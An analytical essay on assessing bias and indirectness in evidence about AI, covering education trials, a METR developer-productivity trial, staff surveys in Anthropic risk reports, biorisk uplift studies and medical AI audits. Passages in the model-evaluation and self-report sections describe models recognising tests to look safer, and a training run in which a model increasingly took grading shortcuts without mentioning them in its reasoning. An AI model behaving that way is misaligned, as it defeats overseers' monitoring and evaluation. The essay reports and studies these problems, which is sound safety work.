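The largest trial had 274 carers in 43 countries. Carers who had used an automated support programme for a month were less depressed than those on a waiting list (effect size 0.37). The gap largely disappeared once the waiting group got the programme too, as one would expect if it worked. But people on a waiting list know they are waiting, which can affect how they feel and how they answer questionnaires.

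Chan and colleagues report in their review that the average session between care-home residents and a conversational system rose from under three minutes to almost 54 minutes after an upgrade to GPT-3.5. They rightly treat this as evidence of engagement, not of better health. They found no adequately powered randomised trial that compared a system based on a large language model with usual care.

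Chan and colleagues conclude that conversational AI shows "consistent directional benefit". This consistency is weaker support than it sounds, because studies in which people knew they had the new technology and researchers chose what to report would tend to have similar results even if the technology did nothing. The reviewers wanted to know how AI compares with ordinary care, so they excluded studies that compared one conversational AI with another. That choice is reasonable, but it removed the design in which it is easiest to keep participants unaware of their group. The reviewers also did not apply GRADE, so the review has no certainty rating for any outcome.

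### When a new teaching method arrives with the tool

Even in a well-run trial, researchers can credit an improvement to the wrong cause. Suppose pupils with ChatGPT get instant feedback on every draft of an essay, while the control group writes alone. If the first group improves more, the feedback may be the reason, and a teacher could have supplied it. Education researchers have debated this problem since 1983, when Richard Clark argued that gains in learning come from the teaching methods used with a medium rather than from the medium itself. Robert Kozma replied in 1991 that media have distinct features that can affect learning when teachers combine them with suitable methods.

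Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, revived the argument in response to a meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, who had pooled 62 studies and found an average effect of 0.70 on academic performance, which is very large for education. Weidlich and colleagues argue that such an effect means little unless the researchers describe exactly what the ChatGPT group did and what the control group did, and use an outcome that validly measures learning. They checked some of the pooled studies and found that only a small minority met all three conditions.

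*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, including Weidlich, 2026) then checked whether the two groups' teaching methods matched in all 62 studies, which contained 63 comparisons. The methods matched in 11 comparisons and differed in 19, and in 18 of those 19 the difference favoured the ChatGPT group. The other 33 had too little detail to tell. The standard was lenient, since any form of feedback in both groups counted as a match. In seven comparisons, only the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test, which is like comparing an open-book exam with a closed-book one.

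That left 41 comparisons with a direct test of unaided learning, and the ChatGPT group did significantly better in 27 of them. In only one of the 27 were the groups clearly comparable in teaching method, practice for the test and time spent. In 11 they were not comparable, and in the other 15 it was impossible to tell. The control group did significantly better in two comparisons, one of which had comparable groups.

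ChatGPT may still have had an effect. Most of the problems are missing information, and if unclear studies are assumed to have met the standard, 43 of the 63 comparisons pass on all three features, instead of six. The comparisons that found no difference were just as badly described, so Lawson and colleagues cannot show that poor matching produced the gains. Even a school that is buying the whole package has reason to care which part of it works. If the useful part is regular feedback, the school might get it more cheaply some other way, and another way of using ChatGPT might not provide it.

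Reviewers using RoB 2 would catch the seven comparisons with unequal tests, because they have to consider whether measurement could have differed between the groups. But RoB 2 has no question about whether the control group received the same teaching as the ChatGPT group. Researchers could follow their plan exactly, receive a low-risk judgement in all five domains, and still be unable to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the teaching. A GRADE panel would have to account for this problem under indirectness.

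### Two tools, opposite ratings

Assessing the risk of bias in a study of software that detects disease on scans requires a different set of questions, because the study may have no treatment groups. The researchers run the software on patients' scans, using patients whose diagnosis they can check, and count the errors.

PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for assessing models that predict or classify health outcomes. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Both parts cover participants and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis. QUADAS-3, published in February 2026, is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. The University of Bristol lists its four domains as participants, index test (the test under study), target condition and analysis. Reviewers first describe an ideal test accuracy trial for their question,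 then judge each accuracy estimate with that trial in mind.

In *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both tools on the same ten studies. The studies tested whether AI could spot a blocked main artery in the brain on a plain CT scan, which hospitals often take before the more detailed scan that can confirm a blockage. In the pooled results, AI working from the image alone found 78% of blockages and expert readers found 62%. Both correctly cleared a little under 90% of the patients without a blockage. The experts' results ranged from 42% of blockages found in one study to 93% in another.

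With PROBAST+AI, the reviewers rated nine of the ten studies at low risk of bias in validation and one as unclear. With QUADAS-3, they rated all ten at high risk.

The most likely explanation is that the two assessments focused on different things. The studies look respectable as validations of a model. All of them tested the software on patients whose data had not been used to develop it, and checked the answers against detailed imaging of the blood vessels. Their weakness is in who the patients were, and all ten failed the participants domain of QUADAS-3. All were retrospective, and in the typical cohort about half the patients had a blocked artery, compared with the 20% that Zhou and colleagues assume for emergency triage. Two studies took their scans from earlier research on stroke treatment. An ideal trial would presumably enrol everyone who arrives with a suspected stroke, including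 the many who turn out to have something else.

The share of patients who have a blockage affects how many of the AI's alarms are correct. At the accuracy the review reports, about 87% of alarms would be correct in a group where half the patients have a blockage. If only 20% have one, the review's figures give 156 correct alarms and 92 false ones per 1,000 patients, so only 63% would be correct. Even that share depends on the software being as accurate on ordinary emergency patients as on the selected ones, and ordinary patients may well be harder to classify.

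The differences between the tools only partly explain the split. PROBAST+AI also has a participants domain, and Moons and colleagues define bias in terms of performance in the target population, so the reviewers could have marked the studies down there. The same people made both sets of judgements and evidently read the two domains differently. A reader who saw only the PROBAST+AI ratings would have thought the evidence much sounder than it is, while one who saw only the QUADAS-3 ratings might have missed that the software had at least passed tests on new patients. Zhou and colleagues considered both sets of ratings and judged the evidence that AI outperforms human readers to be of low certainty, which seems fair.

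### Bias in model evaluations

No risk-of-bias tool for model evaluations is as widely accepted as RoB 2, but the same method applies. The signalling questions in this table are proposals, not items from a published tool, and the last column gives the closest published item for each.

| Problem | Direction of the bias | Proposed signalling question | Closest published item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test material in the training data | Scores too high | Could the questions, the answers or close copies of them have been in the training data? | The definition of data leakage in PROBAST+AI |
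| Weak elicitation | Abilities look too low | Did the testers work as hard to make the model succeed as a determined user would? | RoB 2's question on unsuitable methods of measurement, which include insensitive ones |
| An automated grader with preferences | Favours systems that produce the kind of answer the grader prefers | Did people who did not know which system wrote each answer check a sample of the marks? | RoB 2's question on whether assessors knew who had received which treatment |
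| A model that recognises the test | Behaviour looks safer, and dangerous abilities may look lower | Could the model distinguish the test from ordinary use, and did its behaviour change when it did? | RoB 2's question on whether participants knew their group |

Moons and colleagues define data leakage as the accidental use of development data in an evaluation, which typically makes performance look too good. Suppose a model would solve 60% of a benchmark's problems if it had seen none of them, but a fifth were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they will often have to answer the signalling question with "no information". In RoB 2, that answer raises concern when researchers should have reported the missing fact. The same rule would suit benchmarks, and developers could avoid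 the concern by testing the model on freshly written problems.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. Testers who allow one attempt will report a 10% success rate, but if attempts are independent, a user who makes ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Testing a single attempt can be valid, but it doesn't measure what a persistent user could achieve.

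Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. Such graders may give higher scores to answers that are long, confident, or in the grader's own style. Suppose two systems each answer 60% of questions correctly, and the grader accepts every correct answer. If it also accepts 5% of the first system's wrong answers and 20% of the second's, the scores will be 62% and 68%. The second system's six-point lead comes entirely from the grader's errors. Removing the systems' names from the answers is not enough to prevent this bias, because the style may identify them.

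The hardest of these problems to rule out is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. A model that refuses dangerous requests when they look like test questions, but complies with some of them otherwise, can get a perfect safety score. Running more tests of the same kind will make the score more precise without correcting the error. Testers can compare the model's behaviour on test prompts with its behaviour on realistic ones, and check its written reasoning for signs that it has identified a test. Finding no such signs is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because the written reasoning may leave out things that affect the model's answer.

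The direction of each bias matters more here than in most medical trials, because the same score can support opposite kinds of claim. Leaked test questions raise scores, which exaggerates how good a model is at biology but makes a low score stronger evidence that it knows too little biology to be dangerous. Weak elicitation and test recognition lower scores, which makes a dangerous model look safe. A reviewer cannot assume that leakage and weak elicitation cancel out, because the size of each is usually unknown. For a claim that a model will not help a novice make a biological weapon, the reviewer should therefore concentrate on elicitation and test recognition. Developers who follow STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, would supply some of the facts needed to judge them.

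## Self-reported outcomes

For some outcomes, asking people is the best method. If a nurse and a patient disagree about how much the patient's knee hurts, the patient is right. The same goes for whether a pupil enjoyed a lesson or found an AI tutor patronising.

Self-reports are less reliable when the answer depends on something the person could not observe. "How much does your knee hurt?" is about a present experience. "How long did this task take you?" is about a past event, which people witnessed but can misremember. Answering "How much faster did AI make you?" requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI, which nobody witnessed. In a well-designed pain trial, patients don't have to make that kind of comparison. They rate their pain, and the researchers work out the treatment's effect by comparing the groups. Reports of learning are risky for a similar reason.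 A pupil who does well in practice with a chatbot, as many did in the Turkish experiment, has little reason to expect trouble in the exam.

Participants who know which group they are in may give biased answers, even to a well-chosen question. RoB 2 reviewers therefore consider whether this knowledge could have influenced participants' reports and, if so, whether it probably did. They record some concerns if influence was possible but unlikely, and a high risk of bias if it was likely. Influence is more likely when participants have strong beliefs about a treatment. The tool's guidance gives the example of patients reporting symptoms in homeopathy trials, and many people have strong beliefs about AI too. Self-reported outcomes can still be at low risk of bias, for example when pupils rate two chatbots without knowing which is the new one.

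### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of AI's believed and measured effects on productivity. For this trial, METR recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

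Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers were paid $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

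The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, even though the researchers offered to pay them for accuracy. On average, 34 economists predicted a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

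The 19% comes from a regression that allows for how hard each task looked in advance:

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta \, \mathrm{AI} + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

*T* is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The last term covers everything else. The percentage change in time is *e*^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17. In a plain comparison of averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, partly because the tasks in that group happened to be slightly harder. The forecasts can safely be used to adjust for difficulty because the developers made them before the coin flip.

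The working times were also self-reported, but Becker and colleagues checked them against screen recordings. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the reported times and 25% based on the recordings. The participants therefore tracked their hours accurately but misjudged how AI had affected them. They were reasonable judges of their work in general. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, and they were not slowed down on the tasks where they had expected AI to help most.

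One simple factual self-report was wrong, though. Developers with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor appeared to work about 25% faster with AI, but this subgroup consisted of one person. After publication, a second developer corrected their reported experience, which placed them in the same subgroup. Including that developer reduces the speed-up to roughly zero.

The developers may have thought AI made them faster because it made the work feel easier. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and more writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. One said the work felt like less effort, but others noticed no difference, so this is only a plausible explanation. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. If AI made their work more pleasant, that was a real benefit, and researchers can only measure it by asking the developers.

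The trial was limited to a narrow sample of sixteen developers working on code they knew extremely well. They also knew when they had access to AI, and some said that taking part had led them to overuse it. The gap between their perceived and measured speed is a more robust finding than the slowdown. Even if the true slowdown had been only 2%, they would still have overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 22 percentage points.

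### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

In August 2025, METR (2026) started a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, developers from the first trial | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

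Both of the later intervals are consistent with no effect, but a worse problem is that some developers and tasks are missing from the data. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The pay had also dropped to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but that AI could finish in two.

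Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts nine of them to nine hours each and the tenth to one hour, so the total falls from 100 hours to 82, a saving of 18%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR describes all this as selection, but a GRADE panel would separate it into different problems. Tasks that developers never submitted are a matter of indirectness, because they change which tasks the result applies to without making the comparison unfair. Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. Those are missing data, which can bias the comparison. The time reports had also become less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an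 AI agent was running. That error arises only on tasks with AI, so the first trial's reassuring check against recordings does not apply here.

METR considers the new data only very weak evidence about the size of the effect, and thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit. It also thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. It bases this partly on conversations with participants, a kind of evidence the first trial had undermined, but the measured results moved in the same direction. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as a description of current tools. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, mistakenly reports that the estimate for the original developers hardly changed.

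The lasting lesson of the first trial is that participants' beliefs differed from the measured results. The current size of this gap is unknown. In a later report, METR said it knew of no other study that had collected survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

People may also report accurately on their own work without knowing about the problems it causes for others. *Vibe Coding* cites activity records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents all grew several times faster than the gains. A developer who truthfully reports finishing more work may not know how long a colleague spent checking it.

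### Speed and value in a survey of 349 workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly academics, software engineers and researchers, about how AI tools affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On three other questions, about the value of the work as the respondent, their team or their managers would judge it, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

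A reported speedup can exceed the gain in value because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quick. Suppose a researcher spends 90% of the week on ordinary work that AI does not speed up, and the other 10% on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If we count the website as the time it would have taken by hand, the researcher is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters, the week's work is worth little more than before.

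The researchers checked the answers in several ways. The value questions included how many months the respondent would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have had to hire. Answers to the value questions were moderately correlated, although two questions designed to be nearly equivalent gave noticeably different results. The researchers removed 10 of the original 359 responses for repeated anomalies. They also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. They could see public work by two of the seven, and were confident that both had overstated the gain.

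Such checks catch careless answers but not an error that respondents share, because someone who consistently doubles the true benefit will pass them all. Looking back, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025. That month falls in the middle of the first trial, whose developers expected a similar gain but worked more slowly with AI. Most respondents were different people doing different work, so some may really have gained, but the similarity between their estimates and the developers' mistaken expectations is not very reassuring. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any subgroup, possibly because they knew about the trial. Only about 2% of people invited by email responded, and those with unusual views on AI may have been keener to respond.

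METR nevertheless defends surveys as "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. Surveys cost little, cover many kinds of work, and are easy to run inside AI companies. They also don't require anyone to give up AI, a requirement that undermined the second trial. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the effect on a team better than its members do.

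### Staff surveys as safety evidence

AI developers also use self-reports to support safety claims. One worry is that AI systems will accelerate AI research so much that safeguards cannot keep up, so a company may want to show that its model cannot yet do that research by itself. According to METR, the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reported staff surveys with fewer than 20 respondents each, and the one for Claude Mythos reported a Slack poll of 130 people.

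The Opus 4.6 survey had 16 respondents. Anthropic relied mainly on it when concluding in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, because the model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious weaknesses in this evidence. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as one who put it at one in a million.

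Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. Still, asking only the worried respondents to reconsider can lower the number who say the model met the threshold but cannot raise it. The wording may have had a similar effect, since the table containing the question described capabilities that Anthropic did not expect to see.

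The net direction of the bias is unclear. If staff overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in the first trial did, a survey will make the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. The wording and the follow-ups would make it look less dangerous. Surveying more people would reduce chance variation but would not correct a misconception they all share, as the predictions of the 54 machine-learning experts show.

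METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence outside Anthropic's report. It had tested the model itself, and there were no credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field after months of public use. Without this evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and an answer option such as "below 1%".

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining employee surveys and about 15 interviews alongside internal test results and data on computing power and staffing. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. The estimate was imprecise even with the measured data, ranging from 1.1 to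 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

The fuller evidence led to a less reassuring conclusion than the 16-person survey had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Staff accounts are still used as evidence. In the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, partly because of what Anthropic had disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

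### A model's account of itself

Testers can ask a language model whether it cheated on a task, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Both the answer and the reasoning are self-reports and, like the developers' estimates, may not match what happened. With models, training can also change how they describe their behaviour without changing the behaviour.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning too. A shortcut here is a way to get a good grade without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training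 to 36.4% at the end. Someone who relied on the written reasoning to spot shortcuts would therefore have missed a larger share of them by the end.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run, so anyone counting mentions would have thought a growing problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the reasoning visible, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of training any production model.

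It is unclear whether training generally makes written reasoning harder to monitor. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes earlier findings as inconsistent, so testers need to check each model separately. TNW (2026) reports that in July 2025 about forty researchers, many from leading AI companies, called for standard tests of how well written reasoning can be monitored, with the results to appear in system cards.

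Models are easier to check than people in one respect, because testers can compare a model's account with a log of its actions and run the same task hundreds of times with one detail changed. An admission is also more informative than a denial, because if a model writes that it will fake a result, testers know where to look. But in Google's run, more than a third of the shortcuts eventually came with no such warning.

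### When to rely on self-report

Self-report is enough when a claim is about people's experience. To show that users find an AI tutor pleasant, a company needs a fair sample of users and neutral questions. If it claims that they find the tutor more pleasant than a rival product, it should also hide which product they are using, or accept a lower rating for its evidence if it cannot.

Claims about time, errors or frequency of use need a validation sample, a random subset of participants whose outcomes the researchers also measure directly. Suppose 1,000 teachers who use AI report spending four hours a week on lesson plans, and 1,000 who don't report spending five. Time logs from a subset show that the teachers who use AI spend four and a half hours, while the others report accurately. The saving is then half an hour, not an hour. If both groups had understated their time by half an hour, the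 saving would still be an hour, so the subset must include teachers from both groups. Claims about learning need a test of what pupils can do, because pupils' own reports are a poor substitute.

Reviewers should rate evidence down for risk of bias when participants knew which group they were in, could easily have skewed their answers, and nobody checked those answers against anything else. Surveys in which users estimate AI's effect on themselves are weaker still because they have no control group. Under GRADE, such evidence would start at low certainty, and unchecked answers would usually bring it down to very low. The same should apply to staff surveys in system cards. However many staff respond, a survey can't establish that a risk is very low if its lowest option is "below 50%". A model's denial that it misbehaved should count for little unless testers have compared such denials with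 logs, and for even less if its training penalised admissions.

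## Benchmarks, simulated tasks and superseded models as indirect evidence

A researcher can measure an outcome accurately and still learn little about the question. Suppose a well-run trial finds that an AI tutor raised 14-year-olds' scores on practice problems, and a university cites it as evidence that the current version of the tutor will improve the exam results of the university's students. The trial may be at low risk of bias, but its participants were younger, the tutor was an older version, and the outcome was different. The GRADE term for this mismatch is indirectness.

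*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) tells reviewers to compare the studies with each of the question's four parts, which for an AI claim are the people, the system, what it is compared with, and the outcome. It has them lower the rating only if a difference would probably change the size of the effect. In medicine, this depends on which of the four parts differs.

| Part | Chance that a mismatch lowers the rating in medicine | Example of a mismatch in an AI claim |
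|---|---|---|
| People | Low, because relative effects are usually similar across groups | Experts tested the model, but the claim is about novices |
| System | Intermediate | The trial used last year's model |
| Comparison | Substantial if an effective alternative already exists | The control group had no help, but most pupils have a free chatbot |
| Outcome | High, because stand-in measures often mislead | The model answered questions about a task that somebody would have to carry out |

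AI evaluations probably need to pay more attention to differences between people than medical trials do. The effect of a chatbot depends on what the user asks and whether the user notices mistakes, while a blood pressure pill works whether or not the patient understands it. In the Tutor CoPilot trial, for example, the gain was about twice as large for students of low-rated tutors as for students overall.

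Evidence about a system can also be indirect because people in the study used it more or less than the people the claim is about. Guyatt and colleagues describe a trial in which an invitation to a colonoscopy reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, although many of those invited never went. For people in Norway who did go, the estimated reduction was 45%, but that estimate is at greater risk of bias. The 18% is direct evidence for a government planning a screening programme and indirect evidence for a patient deciding whether to attend. Similarly, the average effect of offering students an AI tutor is direct evidence for a school deciding whether to buy it, but indirect evidence for a parent who will make sure their child uses it.

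Indirect evidence still counts as evidence. Guyatt and colleagues criticise guideline panels that say there is no evidence on a treatment for children when good trials in adults exist. They also accept indirect evidence more readily for harms than for benefits, because a drug's side effects are often similar whatever illness it treats.

### Surrogate outcomes

Researchers use surrogate outcomes because they are quicker and cheaper to measure than the outcomes that matter. A benchmark score becomes a surrogate when someone cites it as evidence about what will happen to people. Reviewers may lower the rating of the evidence by two levels for a poor surrogate. For example, when the outcome of interest is fractures in people with kidney failure, Guyatt and colleagues would subtract two levels if a trial measured only calcium and phosphate metabolism, but perhaps only one if it measured bone density,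 which probably predicts fractures better.

Researchers validate a surrogate by establishing two associations, according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*. At the individual level, people with better surrogate results should also have better final outcomes. For example, people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes. At the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more should also improve the final outcome more. The trial-level association is harder to establish because it requires many trials that measured both outcomes. It also matters most for judging a new treatment, since a treatment may change the surrogate without affecting the final outcome.

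Surrogate endpoints in medicine often lack strong evidence that they predict patient outcomes. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 appraisals of cancer treatments by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service. The appraisals discussed 37 surrogates, of which only 11 had support from randomised trials. Another seven had observational evidence, 12 relied on clinical opinion, and seven had no supporting evidence.

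Practice scores can be a very poor surrogate for learning, as an experiment with Turkish high-school pupils shows. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, GPT Base, and a version that gave hints, GPT Tutor. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* compares the pupils who used each chatbot with those who practised without AI.

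| Group | Practice score compared with control | Unaided exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Within each group, pupils who did well in practice probably also did well in the exam, so practice scores might pass the individual-level check. But they fail the trial-level check, because GPT Base raised practice scores and lowered exam scores, while GPT Tutor raised practice scores far more and did not improve exam scores. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". If so, the practice score partly measured how well GPT-4 does mathematics. One experiment can't establish how practice and exam effects are related in general, but it is enough reason to reject practice scores as evidence of learning when pupils had AI during practice.

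### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Nobody can ethically test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so all evidence on that question is indirect. Two studies published in 2026 show how much the results depend on the choice of stand-in task. Both compared novices who had AI and the internet with novices who had only the internet, and both used leading models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

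In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), participants worked on questions and problems on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modelled virus production.

| | Computer study | Laboratory trial |
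|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 people from non-science backgrounds and 47 with science or engineering backgrounds | 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates |
| Assignment | The 10 alternated between having AI and not having it; the 47 were in one group or the other at random | Random |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
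| Main outcome | Accuracy on eight benchmarks | Completion of three core tasks |
| Without AI | About 5% | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| With AI | Over 17% | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Ratio (95% interval) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, which is still a large effect. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

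So few people finished the laboratory workflow that the main comparison could show little about whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. After seeing how low the rates were, they combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

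The studies used largely the same models, so the choice of models can't explain the gap between their results. The participants differed somewhat, but the difference in the outcome measured seems a more likely reason. Laboratory work takes physical skill, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices can't always tell when a model is wrong or think of the right follow-up question. As the weeks passed, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

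The computer study supports the claim that models from early 2025 made novices much better at answering hard biology questions, but not that novices could do the laboratory work. If AI had raised the odds of completing the laboratory workflow by the same factor of 4.16, about 23% of the AI group would have finished. That would be 3.4 times the other group's rate, a ratio outside the trial's interval. The laboratory trial is therefore evidence against the benchmark gain carrying over in full, but it is compatible with AI doubling a novice's chances of finishing.

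Even the laboratory trial is only indirect evidence for the claim about weapons. The researchers set separate tasks instead of one continuous project, and they supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants did not have to obtain either. They also used models without the usual safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. This was suitable for testing what the models could contribute, but it makes the trial indirect evidence about products that have the classifiers on. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

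Most developers have had much less evidence. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, looked at eight AI companies' biology tests and found no published tests for four of the companies. Benchmarks made up roughly 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models already scored near the maximum on most public benchmarks. The other tests were often impossible to interpret. In one Anthropic test, the threshold for significant additional risk was five times a baseline score of 25%, which would be 125%, and the system card did not give the range of possible scores.

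Ho and Berg consider a low benchmark score good evidence that a model adds little risk, and a high score ambiguous. This makes sense if knowledge is necessary for the work but not sufficient. A biology benchmark can then be a fair surrogate for safety but a poor one for danger, and it no longer provides reassurance once models outscore experts. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely right to add protections to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

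In a post for METR, one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial notes that it took four people more than a year to set up and run, while a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were at work. The researcher therefore proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that developers can run on every model. A danger discovered months after release is tolerable only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards, which it cannot do for a model that anyone can download.

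The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark. Finding skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money. Trials of how AI helps teams of experts would be harder to run than trials with novices, but they may matter more for the worst outcomes. According to the post, a trial may also underestimate real-world ability, because many participants are slow to learn how to use the models well. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

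### Usefulness claims in medical AI

Medical AI has a similar problem with surrogates, on a larger scale. In *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, Feng (2026) audited 177 studies that compared a model combining several kinds of patient data, such as a scan and blood tests, with a model using only one kind. The usual measure was the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

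Feng took 81 of the studies from an earlier review and sampled the other 96 from newer work, so the figures for newer studies are estimates.

| | Earlier studies | Newer studies |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed clinical usefulness or better care | 84% | 88% |
| Tested the improvement on data from another site, population or setting | 28% | 21% |
| Assessed whether the model would lead to better decisions | 10% | 24% |
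| Tested the model prospectively | 0% | 0% |

In a prospective test, the model predicts outcomes for new patients before anyone knows them. Without such a test, a study can show that the extra scan contains information, but not that patients are better off if doctors order it. Most claims of usefulness were hedged, for example that a model "could" support decisions. Only about 4% of the earlier studies and 14% of the newer ones stated that care would improve. But studies with almost no evidence about decisions claimed usefulness about as often as the rest, so a reader can learn very little from the claim.

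The audit also shows that a weak comparison can exaggerate a model's gain. In the 78 studies where Feng could check, the combined model beat the best single-source model by an average of 0.046. If the researchers had left out that model, the average gain would have appeared to be 0.108. The largest gain in the audit, 0.532, came from a study of 18 patients in which the comparison model scored 0.26, well below chance.

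### When evidence expires

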